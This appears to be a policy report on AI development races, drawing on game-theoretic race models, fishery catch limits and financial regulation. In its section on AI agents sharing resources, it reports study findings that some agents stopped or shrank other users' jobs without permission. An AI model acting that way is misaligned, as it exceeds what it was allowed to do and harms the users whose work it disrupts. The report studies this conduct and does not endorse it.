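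Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this is more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they choose complete safety.

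Knowing more about rivals increases the risk of disaster in this model. If both teams in the example know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The leader can then take only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little when the lead is narrow.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, replaced the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing. Two states compete for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. If the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control, and catastrophe strikes both states. A safe win is worth 1, and the cost of catastrophe can be any multiple of that. For two equally capable states, where the loser gets nothing and technological uncertainty is low, the model's formulas give these results:

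| Cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of a safe win | Each state's best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Do what the other does |
| Above 8.9 | Pause, whatever the other does |

The middle row is a stag hunt. If the loser still gets 30% of what the winner gets, the two boundaries fall to 0.8 and 5.9, so sharing the benefits of AI would make a pause easier to sustain. If one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other races to overtake it.

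Roussel and colleagues present the severity of catastrophe as a departure from the earlier model, but it has the same effect as a lower e, because the difference between winning and losing matters less when catastrophe is much worse than losing. The bigger change is the all-or-nothing choice, which creates the stag hunt. They also assume that a pause removes all risk, which favours pausing. The evidence that governments are becoming more worried consists largely of open letters, opinion polls and summits, which do not show how much a government would give up to avoid the danger.

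Other researchers have also departed from a pure prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the contest between states as a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint is the sounder strategy. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) concludes that adding cumulative existential risk to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

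These models mostly treat the race as a single decision, so firms can't watch a rival and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms decide when to stop developing. If the danger is small compared with the profit from a better product, each firm continues whatever the other does. If the danger is large, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain point. When they find out slowly, both may race until disaster. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals increases the danger, but here it can reduce it, because a firm can respond to its rival's restraint by holding back too.

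In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh add a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research advances. The firms are in danger only while the more capable of their systems is above it. They race if the hazard is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable and they can keep to a safe pace. At intermediate hazard levels, either outcome is possible. Faster safety research favours the safe pace, but hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain. But in the model both firms know exactly where the threshold is, and Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that cooperation may depend on that knowledge.

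Some AI executives describe their position as a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed but thought an agreement would be hard to enforce. In September Amodei called for a slower pace, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced support. Such statements are weak evidence of a stag hunt because they are easy to make. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to stop, and would have reason to promise to stop too.

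Even if all developers fear the same catastrophe, each may count only its own share of the harm. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three developers moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing takes them 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. A developer that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partway. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a starting scenario, so the results are no more certain than that scenario. Still, the comparison suggests that without a common rule, developers who fear the same catastrophe may go much faster than they would choose together.

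People playing an AI race game seem to respond more to their opponent than to the level of danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, done after the preregistered hypotheses failed. As in the earlier race model *To regulate or not* (2019), a player's unsafe choices raised only their own risk, so the experiment does not test whether a danger to both players would restrain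 them.

### Capability thresholds as danger lines

Developers' safety policies also set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. In 2025, the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included thresholds for such weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. If rivals recognised the same threshold and feared the consequences of crossing it, each would have a self-interested reason to stop there.

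The companies' thresholds are similar but not identical. For AI research, Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. OpenAI's lower threshold was a model as useful as giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Each company also judges for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold, and the answer is often unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. That was cautious, but a rival with the same test results could have decided otherwise.

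Nobody knows how close these lines are to real danger. Suppose a disaster will begin with one of the next 20 model releases, each equally likely. The next release then carries a 5% risk, and a developer that counts only its own losses will go ahead unless it would lose more than 20 times the release's profit in the disaster. If the disaster were known to begin with one of the next two releases, the risk would be 50%, and a loss of more than twice the profit would deter the developer. Barrett and Dannenberg's students withheld their chips because of the same calculation. The loss from extinction would exceed either multiple, but a company's owners may think extinction is far less likely, and they would bear only a small part of the losses from a lesser disaster.

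Companies can also move their lines. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic's policy had a similar provision. Such a clause makes sense in a stag hunt, but it also lets the least cautious developer release the rest from their promises. If each of six developers were 95% likely to respect a line, independently of the others, the chance that all six would respect it would be only 74%. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted science to determine the threshold because a political one would not have been credible. A threshold that a company sets for itself has the same weakness.

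Capability thresholds therefore do not yet give rivals a common danger line, though they could help governments draw one. All developers would need to use the same tests, and someone other than the developer would have to judge the results. Governments can agree on a precise limit without knowing exactly where the danger begins, as the ozone treaty's members did when they limited CFCs without knowing exactly how much the atmosphere could bear. But crossing an agreed limit does not automatically bring disaster, so governments would have to penalize violations themselves.

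## Catch limits and fishing rights

Governments have set and enforced fishing limits for decades. A limit on the total catch can protect the fish, but on its own it makes fishers race to catch as much as they can before the limit is reached. Dividing the catch into private shares usually ends the race, but people then argue about who should own them.

### Why free entry depletes a fishery

The economist H. Scott Gordon explained in 1954 why fishing boats keep entering a fishery until none of them earns a profit. The biologist Milner Schaefer supplied the equation for the fish. In the Gordon–Schaefer model, a stock of X tonnes grows each year by

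rX(1 − X/K),

where K is the largest stock the sea can support and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. Growth is slow when few fish are left to breed, and slow again when the sea is nearly full. Boats catch qEX tonnes a year, where E is the fishing effort and q is the fraction of the stock that one unit of effort catches. The stock is steady when the catch equals the growth, so

X = K(1 − qE/r).

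Suppose a fish stock has an intrinsic growth rate of r = 0.5 a year and a carrying capacity of K = 1,000 tonnes, and each unit of fishing effort catches a fraction q = 0.001 of the stock a year. Fish sell for $1,000 a tonne and a unit of effort costs $200 a year, so fishing breaks even at a stock of 200 tonnes.

| Effort | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
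| 100 | 800 | 80 | $60,000 |
| 200 | 600 | 120 | $80,000 |
| 250 | 500 | 125 | $75,000 |
| 400 | 200 | 80 | $0 |

Profit is highest at an effort of 200, but free entry pushes effort higher. A newcomer who adds one unit catches fish worth about $600 and makes a profit of about $400. The extra fishing also lowers the stock by 2 tonnes, which costs the other boats about $400 in total, but the newcomer does not bear that loss. Boats keep arriving until effort reaches 400 and nobody makes a profit. The fleet then catches 80 tonnes a year, and a quarter of the effort could catch the same amount from a stock four times as large.

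### The race to fish

Suppose a government sets a total catch limit of 120 tonnes and closes the season once boats have landed that much. If ten boats each catch a tonne a day, the season lasts 12 days and each boat lands 12 tonnes. If one owner buys a boat that is twice as fast, the season shrinks to about 11 days, and that owner lands nearly 22 tonnes while the others land about 11 each. If all ten owners buy faster boats, the season lasts six days and each owner lands 12 tonnes again, but now has a more expensive boat to pay for. The limit protects the fish but leaves the owners in a prisoner's dilemma.

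Gordon saw this in Canada's Atlantic lobster fishery, where fishers responded to a shorter season by setting more traps. According to teaching notes from the University of Ottawa, he estimated that half the traps could have caught the same amount. Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers economists say catch shares work* (2017) recounts that boats in parts of Alaska used to land the whole year's limit of Pacific halibut in under a week. Crews had to go out in bad weather or miss the season, and most of the fish had to be frozen because it all arrived at once.

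A catch share gives each owner a right to part of the total limit. If each of the ten owners has a right to 12 tonnes, a faster boat brings in no extra fish, and an owner can wait for calm seas or a better price. If owners may also sell their shares, economists call them individual transferable quotas. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, in *Slowing the race to fish*, compare the idea to emissions trading. Shares may also give owners some reason to support a strict government limit, because a share is worth more when the fish stock is larger.

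### What the quota studies found

Shares seem to slow the race. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, matched each of 39 American fisheries that adopted shares with a similar one that did not, and compared their seasons before and after the change. Boats with shares took about a month longer on average to land their catch, according to KPBS's *The Race To Fish Slows Down* (2017).

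A few seasons became shorter. Birkenbach's thesis, *More Value From the Same Fish* (2018), reports that in New England the cod season lengthened but the haddock season shortened. Boats that spread out their catch of a valuable species may catch a cheaper one earlier. The effect on prices was also mixed. Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues studied the same 39 fisheries in *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?* and found that prices rose mainly for fish that buyers want fresh.

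In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) used catch records for 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003 to test whether transferable quotas prevent collapse. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was less than 10% of its historical peak. By 2003, 121 of the fisheries had transferable quotas, and collapse was about half as common among them as among the rest. The share of collapsed fisheries was growing by about half a percentage point a year among those without transferable quotas, and adopting the quotas roughly cancelled that trend. Costello and colleagues calculated that if every fishery had adopted them in 1970, only 9% would have been in collapse in 2003, compared with the actual figure of about 27%.

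The main objection is selection bias, because governments may introduce quotas where a fishery is healthy and has profits to share, or as an emergency measure where it is failing. Costello and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing quota fisheries with others in the same region or for similar species. But Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, found that the two groups were already following different trends before the quotas began.

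Isaksen and Richter adjusted for differences that changed over time. They also used a country's quota schemes for forests, water or pollution as a sign that it favoured such policies regardless of the state of its fish. They estimated that fishing quotas lowered the probability of collapse by 7–8% on average. The benefit appeared only after about a decade and was larger where owners could sell their quotas and where property rights were secure.

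Both studies mostly infer the state of a stock from its catch, but a strict limit can also make the catch small. For the few stocks with direct estimates of abundance, Isaksen and Richter found no statistically significant effect, and they cite several other studies with similar results. The effect of shares is also hard to separate from that of the total limit that comes with them. Isaksen and Richter consider a follow-up by Costello, Lynham and colleagues (2010), *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability*, suggestive evidence that shares have an effect beyond that of the limit. Overall, the evidence that shares slow the race to fish is stronger than the evidence that they protect fish stocks.

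Fishery management as a whole has a better record. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn et al., 2020) compiled data on scientifically assessed stocks, which supply half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached their targets. Regions with less-developed management caught fish at three times the rate of the assessed stocks and had half the abundance. Some of that difference is probably because countries that can afford to assess their stocks are wealthier and police fishing better.

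The average also depends on how researchers calculate it. Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021), in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, tried ten methods, some of which gave large stocks more weight than small ones. Four of the ten showed no recovery, and up to 48% of individual stocks were still below target in 2016.

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) also covers stocks without full assessments. Its 2025 review of 2,570 stocks classed 35.5% as overfished. About 93% of stocks in the Northeast Pacific, which includes Alaska, were at sustainable levels, compared with about 35% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea.

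### Who owns the catch

Governments usually base the first shares on each boat's past catch, which rewards those who fished hardest. Iceland did this in 1983, according to the UN Human Rights Committee, which considered a case about the system. Two Icelandic fishermen who had worked at sea since boyhood applied for quotas, but the authorities refused them and they fished anyway. In October 2007 the committee found that Iceland had violated a UN treaty's ban on discrimination (International Collective in Support of Fishworkers, 2021), because the system favoured the original recipients of permanent quotas (IceNews). The ruling was not binding.

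Trading then tends to concentrate ownership. After New England introduced shares, the number of boats catching cod, haddock and similar fish fell from 601 to 450, and a fifth of the operations ended up with about 85% of the earnings, according to Mongabay. In the Gordon–Schaefer model, a smaller fleet makes the fishery profitable. But when owners sell their shares and leave, their crews may lose their jobs without compensation. Newcomers have to buy shares to enter the fishery, and in 2017 the right to catch halibut in parts of Alaska cost about $60 a pound.

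Some programmes limit these effects. Alaska caps how much halibut quota one person can own and, with few exceptions, bars companies from buying it. Since the 1990s, six non-profit organisations representing 65 small, largely Indigenous communities on the state's western coast have held about 10% of the Bering Sea quotas. Berman (2024), in *Long-term effects of group rights to fisheries*, used census surveys from 1990 to 2016 to compare residents of these communities with people in nearby communities that were not eligible. Earnings and incomes rose more in the communities with quotas.

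### The collapse of Newfoundland's cod

Newfoundland's northern cod collapsed even though Canada limited the catch every year and the offshore trawler companies had held individual shares of the limit since the early 1980s. In 1989 government scientists concluded that they had overestimated the stock and that their usual rule called for a limit of about 125,000 tonnes. Ministers feared heavy job losses and set it at 235,000 tonnes. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their work. It did not reopen the commercial fishery until 2024, with a limit of 18,000 tonnes.

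Shares of the catch should have given the trawler companies a reason to want a lower limit, but any such interest was too weak to outweigh the fear of unemployment. Citing the northern cod, Britten and colleagues warn that managers have strong short-term incentives to act on the most optimistic estimate. A limit on AI would face similar pressure if it threatened jobs or investment and the evidence of danger could be interpreted optimistically.

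### Commons that govern themselves

Some communities manage a shared resource without private shares or government quotas. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied many of them in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In Alanya, Turkey, about a hundred fishers listed the good fishing spots and drew lots for them each September. Every day each boat moved to the next spot, so they all got a turn at the best ones. Cheating was easy to catch, because anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the fisher assigned to it that day.

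Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lasting commons tend to share. The right-hand column below is an inference from how each condition works.

| Ostrom's condition | Does it need a small, stable group? |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | No, but someone must be able to keep outsiders out |
| Rules that suit local conditions | No, though local users often know those conditions best |
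| Users can help change the rules | Partly, since large groups need representatives |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Yes, if users watch one another; no, if they hire inspectors |
| Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences | Yes, if they rely on reputation; no, if an authority keeps records |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | Partly, since courts can replace personal contact but cost more |
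| The government accepts the users' right to organise | No |
| For large resources, local groups are part of larger organisations | No, this is how large systems can meet the other conditions |

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found the conditions well supported, though mostly for local resources.

Frontier developers are few enough to know one another, but their number changes and they cannot easily see what their rivals are training. A fisher in Alanya who helps to ruin the local stock loses a livelihood, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on people outside the industry. Self-government might therefore protect developers without protecting everyone else. Consolidation could make it easier for developers to cooperate, as Isaksen and Richter note about quota owners, but it would give the remaining companies more power over everyone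 else.

### Ending subsidies for overfishing

Many governments that limit fishing also subsidize it. Suppose the government in the earlier example covers half the cost of fishing. The break-even stock falls from 200 tonnes to 100, free entry raises effort from 400 to 450, and the yearly catch drops from 80 tonnes to 45. The subsidy costs taxpayers $45,000 a year, and boat owners still make no profit. Rashid Sumaila and colleagues estimated in 2019 that governments spent about $35 billion a year on fishing subsidies, including $22 billion that increased fishing capacity.

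The World Trade Organization's fisheries subsidies agreement took effect on 15 September 2025. It bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks unless there are measures to rebuild them, and for fishing in parts of the high seas that no regional body regulates. Members are still negotiating a general ban on subsidies that increase fishing capacity. If they do not agree on wider rules within four years, the agreement ends unless they decide to keep it. It is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on fish stocks.

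An AI agreement could likewise begin by limiting public money for chip factories and data centres. But many governments spend this money for national security reasons and would find it harder to give up than fuel subsidies for trawlers.

### Closing the central Arctic before anyone fished there

Restraint is easier when no one yet earns a living from the activity. As the summer ice retreated, about 2.8 million square kilometres of high seas around the North Pole began to open to shipping. Nine countries and the European Union signed an agreement in 2018 to keep commercial fishing out. The signatories included the countries around the Arctic Ocean and distant fishing powers such as China, Japan and South Korea. The ban took effect in June 2021 and lasts 16 years, with automatic five-year extensions unless a party objects. The parties are jointly studying whether boats could fish there sustainably.

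The negotiators had a warning from the nearby central Bering Sea, where fleets from several countries rushed to catch pollock outside any country's waters in the 1980s. The catch peaked at well over a million tonnes a year and then collapsed. Governments did not agree to stop fishing there until the early 1990s, and the stock has not recovered enough to reopen the fishery.

No commercial fishery has started in the central Arctic, but this is weak evidence that the agreement works. Ice still covers much of the area for most of the year, and nobody has shown that it holds enough fish to be profitable. A stronger test will come if someone finds a valuable stock. Still, the agreement shows that rival powers, including the United States, Russia and China, can agree to wait for evidence when they give up little by waiting.

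Some possible AI activities are at a similar stage, since nobody has yet built superintelligence. But the companies trying to build it have investors, customers and data centres, and each step toward it brings in money. An AI ban would resemble the Arctic agreement more closely if it covered something that no company sells yet and no current product depends on.

### A cap on training compute

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a much broader ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²²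 and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

The draft limits the size of each training run, not the total amount of training. One developer's run does not use up another's allowance, so there is no race to train before a limit is reached and no need to divide a total into shares. This suits a danger that depends mainly on the most capable model. A cap on total compute would raise the problems of tradable permits and Iceland's problem of how to allocate the first shares. If governments divided compute according to past use, the current leaders would keep their advantage, and developers who expected such a rule would have a reason to use as much compute as possible before it began.

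Limiting compute restricts an input, like limiting the number of boats, whereas a catch limit applies to the fish caught. The AI equivalent of a catch limit would be a limit on what a model can do, but developers cannot reliably measure that until they have trained the model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so they set their threshold low, below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

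### How efficiency erodes a limit

Limits on fishing effort weaken over time because boats get better at finding and catching fish. Palomares and Pauly, in *On the Creeping Increase of Vessels' Fishing Power* (2019), found that fishing power typically grows by 2–4% a year. At 2%, it doubles in about 35 years. If a government holds effort at 200 in the earlier example, the stock will have fallen from 600 tonnes to 200 when q has doubled, as low as free entry would have left it with the old boats. The economic model in *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons* also implies that better technology undermines the institutions that protect a resource.

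AI training becomes more efficient much faster. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Current progress may be faster or slower, but the table below shows how these rates would affect a fixed limit.

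| Years after the limit begins | Fishing power of the same effort, at 2% a year | Effective power of the same training compute, halving every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 times | 2.8 times |
| 5 | 1.10 times | About 180 times |
| 10 | 1.22 times | About 33,000 times |

At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the 10²⁴ limit about 16 months after R1's release. To hold capability steady, the coalition would have to cut the limit by about 65% a year. After about four and a half years of such cuts, the ban would begin at 10²², a level at which the draft begins to monitor training but does not ban it.

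Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient. If that worked, the compute cap would lose its effect more slowly. The cap might itself slow such research, since researchers often need large training runs to test new methods, but it would also give developers a stronger reason to find ways to train with less compute. Salmon boat owners in Alaska's Bristol Bay responded similarly to a 32-foot limit on boat length by building wider boats. Research is also harder to monitor than boats or chips, because a useful idea can spread in a conversation.

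### AI agents that share a resource

AI systems can also overuse a commons. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues had groups of language-model agents share a simulated fishing lake, a pasture or a river that their factories polluted. With most models, the groups soon ruined the resource. Even the best model's groups preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs across the three settings.

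Newer agents can fail in other ways. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single agent that served everyone, across 77 scenarios. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget that was too small to run all their AI jobs. The table gives the value of the work that two of Anthropic's models completed, as a percentage of the best possible result.

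| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent each, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent each, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Besides the overuse, many agents never acted at all, and this became more common as teams grew. In teams of four Sonnet 5 agents, 66% acted during the run, compared with only 10% in teams of sixteen. Some agents built on OpenAI and Alibaba models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually produced more valuable work.

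In another setting, personal assistants placed a shared order or booking. One user always had a special request, and in nearly every run that request was sent to the agent that completed the order. But in a third to a half of cases, the agent completed the order or booking before the request had reached its working context. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed succeeded, compared with about 46% when they reran them without the block.

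The single agent saw every user's request, so the comparison partly measures the value of that information. But separate agents can do well with better rules. In a simulated clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. In the budget setting, adding an agent to direct the others improved results at every team size.

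Agents built on the same model may also waste a resource because they all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could send requests to two places, A and B, and had to use both to finish all eight jobs. When every agent in a group had the same number in its prompt, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to A and finished only six jobs. When each agent had a different number, about the same share of requests went to A, but nine groups split their requests well enough to finish all eight jobs. Human skippers spread out over the fishing grounds without a rule requiring it because they differ in experience and judgment.

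These remedies need someone who controls the shared system and can appoint a leader or block a checkout. Paliskara and colleagues point out that there may be no such person when strangers' agents interact, just as there is none for boats on an unregulated sea.

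## Buffers, trading halts and orderly failure in finance

Overfishing usually takes years to ruin a fish stock, but a financial system can break down in days. Firms that sell assets to protect themselves lower the value of what others own. Systemic risk is the risk that one failure spreads in this way until the whole system stops working. Regulators have tried to reduce it by making banks hold larger buffers, pausing markets when prices move too fast, and planning how a bank can fail without bringing down others.

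### How forced sales spread

A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 95 has equity of 5, which is the owners' own money. If the assets lose 1%, they fall to 99 and equity falls to 4, so the ratio of assets to equity rises from 20 to almost 25. To restore the old ratio, the bank must shrink its assets to 80 by selling 19 and using the proceeds to repay debt. A bank with the same assets but equity of 10 would have assets of 99 and equity of 9 after the same loss, and would need to sell only 9 to return to its original ratio of 10.

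Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2014), in *Vulnerable Banks*, give the general rule for a bank that returns to its old ratio by selling assets:

sales = assets × (debt ÷ equity) × percentage loss.

The sales then lower the prices of assets that other banks hold. Suppose ten identical banks hold the same bonds, and every 100 of sales lowers the price by 0.5%.

| | Each bank starts with equity of 5 | Each bank starts with equity of 10 |
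|---|---|---|
| Initial fall in price | 1% | 1% |
| Each bank sells | 19 | 9 |
| Price falls again by | 0.95% | 0.45% |
| Each bank sells another | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Price falls again by | 0.72% | 0.18% |

After two rounds of selling, the thinly protected banks have pushed prices down more than the original shock did, though none of them has acted recklessly. If one of the ten had refused to sell in the first round, the price would still have fallen by 0.86%, instead of 0.95%.

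Losses can also reach banks that never owned the bonds. A bank that loses money on bonds may sell other assets, which lowers their price for the banks that hold them. In Greenwood and colleagues' model, the danger a bank poses to others is the product of its size, its debt relative to equity, its exposure to the shock and the overlap between its holdings and theirs. A small bank with heavy debts can therefore be very fragile without endangering others. When they applied the model to European banks in the debt crisis of 2010–2011, they found that mergers between the most exposed banks would have helped little, but modest injections of equity into the right banks could have cut the system's vulnerability by more than half. The model assumes that banks sell part of everything they own without considering whether selling will help, so it probably fits a panic better than an ordinary downturn.

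Regulation can force banks to sell assets when prices fall. Banks must keep their equity above a minimum share of their assets, and a bank close to the minimum has to sell to stay above it. *Price mediated contagion through capital ratio requirements with VWAP liquidation prices* (2019) describes these forced sales as an unintended consequence of capital rules that amplified losses in 2008.

Firms can end up with the same holdings because they use similar models. In August 2007, one or more large funds that chose shares by statistical methods had to sell quickly. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, summarise research showing that losses spread to many independently managed funds that had similar portfolios but no formal connection to one another. Each fund could have checked its own model carefully and still missed the danger, which came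 from the number of others making the same trades.

### Capital buffers and lending limits

The best causal evidence on buffers comes from Spain. In 2000 the Bank of Spain began requiring banks to set aside part of their profits in good years, following a formula, before any particular loan had gone bad. Banks could use this money to cover losses in bad years. *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2017) found that during the financial crisis, an extra percentage point of buffer increased credit to firms by 9 percentage points, the firms' employment by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point.

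The researchers used records of individual loans to compare how different banks treated the same firm at the same time. Simply comparing strong and weak banks would have been misleading, because strong banks may have healthier customers. The rules were not a randomised experiment, but comparing loans to the same firm removes most of the effect of that firm's own condition.

The buffers did much less to restrain the boom. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012) reported in an earlier version of the paper that banks that had to set aside more reduced their lending after 2000. But their customers found other lenders and within three quarters were borrowing as much as before. Firms could not switch so easily in the crisis, which is why their own bank's buffer mattered so much then. The buffers were also too small for the crisis, and Spain borrowed about €41 billion from its European partners to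 recapitalise its banks.

Other countries have relied more on limits, such as a cap on mortgages as a share of the house's price. Araujo, Patnam and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Macroprudential Policy*, combined more than 6,000 estimates from 58 studies of such measures. In studies of whole countries, a typical tightening lowered annual credit growth by about 0.6 percentage points. Limits on mortgages reduced household borrowing but had no statistically significant effect on house prices. Stricter rules on setting money aside for bad loans had no statistically significant effect on credit. These findings are compatible with the Spanish result, because the meta-analysis measured whether tightening slowed lending within a year, whereas Spain's buffers helped when banks drew on them.

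Studies of individual banks and firms found effects up to three times as large as studies of whole countries did. One reason is leakage, meaning that foreign banks and firms outside banking regulation lent more when rules tightened. Araujo and colleagues roughly estimated that leakage offset more than half of the reduction in bank lending from liquidity rules, which require banks to keep cash or assets they can sell quickly. Another reason is that almost 80% of the country-level estimates came from samples too small or noisy to detect an effect of the expected size.

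These results mostly concern the amount of credit, which is only a warning sign of a crisis. Few studies have tested whether the rules make banking crises less likely, partly because crises are rare. There is good evidence that buffers soften a crisis for borrowers and fairly good evidence that limits slow lending somewhat, but the evidence on whether either prevents a crisis is weak.

### The flash crash and China's trading halts

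On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. A fund manager had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to make up 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

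According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Investors who were reducing their holdings, including the one running the program, sold a net total of about 80,000, while long-term buyers took only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers then returned and the price began to rise, even though the program that had started the trouble kept selling until 2:51. The pause seems to have worked by giving other traders time to notice that prices were low.

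The price might have recovered without the pause. The pause also applied to only one market. Trading in individual shares broke down separately, and some shares briefly sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of these trades. In June the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a five-minute halt for any stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

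China introduced trading halts for its whole stock market in January 2016. If the main index moved by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved by 7%, the market closed for the day. Prices hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January they fell 5% within about 15 minutes. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% almost at once, and the market closed less than half an hour after it had opened. The regulator withdrew the halts that evening and said they had caused a "magnet effect". As prices approached a limit, investors hurried to sell before trading stopped.

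The magnet effect is plausible, but two days of trading cannot prove it. Investors were also worried about China's currency and the end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. The index fell another 5% on 11 January, when the halts were no longer in force. Still, the design encouraged investors to sell quickly, because a further fall of only two percentage points after the pause would close the market. American rules pause the whole market at a fall of 7% and again at 13%. They stopped trading four times in March 2020, and prices never reached the second limit.

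A short trading pause can interrupt a sell-off in which falling prices lead people to sell, pushing prices down further. It does little when investors have other reasons to sell, and if they expect a pause, they have a reason to sell sooner.

### Whether bank failures have become orderly

After 2008, governments tried to make it possible for a large bank to fail without a public rescue. Large banks had to write resolution plans, or "living wills", describing how the authorities could close or restructure them while payments and other essential services continued. Shareholders would lose their money first, followed by certain bondholders. If investors believed this, they would have more reason to discourage risky behaviour.

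Orderly failure has worked at least once for a sizeable bank. In June 2017, European authorities took over Spain's Banco Popular overnight, wiped out its shareholders and junior bondholders, and sold it to Santander for one euro. Taxpayers contributed nothing and customers kept their accounts.

The bank failures of 2023 were a harder test. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked for about $100 billion more the next day. The bank had filed its first resolution plan three months earlier. American deposit insurance covers $250,000 per customer at each bank, and most of the bank's deposits exceeded that limit. The government nevertheless protected all deposits there and at Signature Bank in New York, because it feared runs on other banks. Shareholders lost their investments, and other banks paid for the guarantee through a special charge.

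Switzerland had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, one of about thirty banks that regulators considered most important to the world's financial system. When the bank nearly failed that same month, the government instead arranged for its rival UBS to buy it, with central bank loans and a state guarantee against some of the losses. The finance minister said that following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis.

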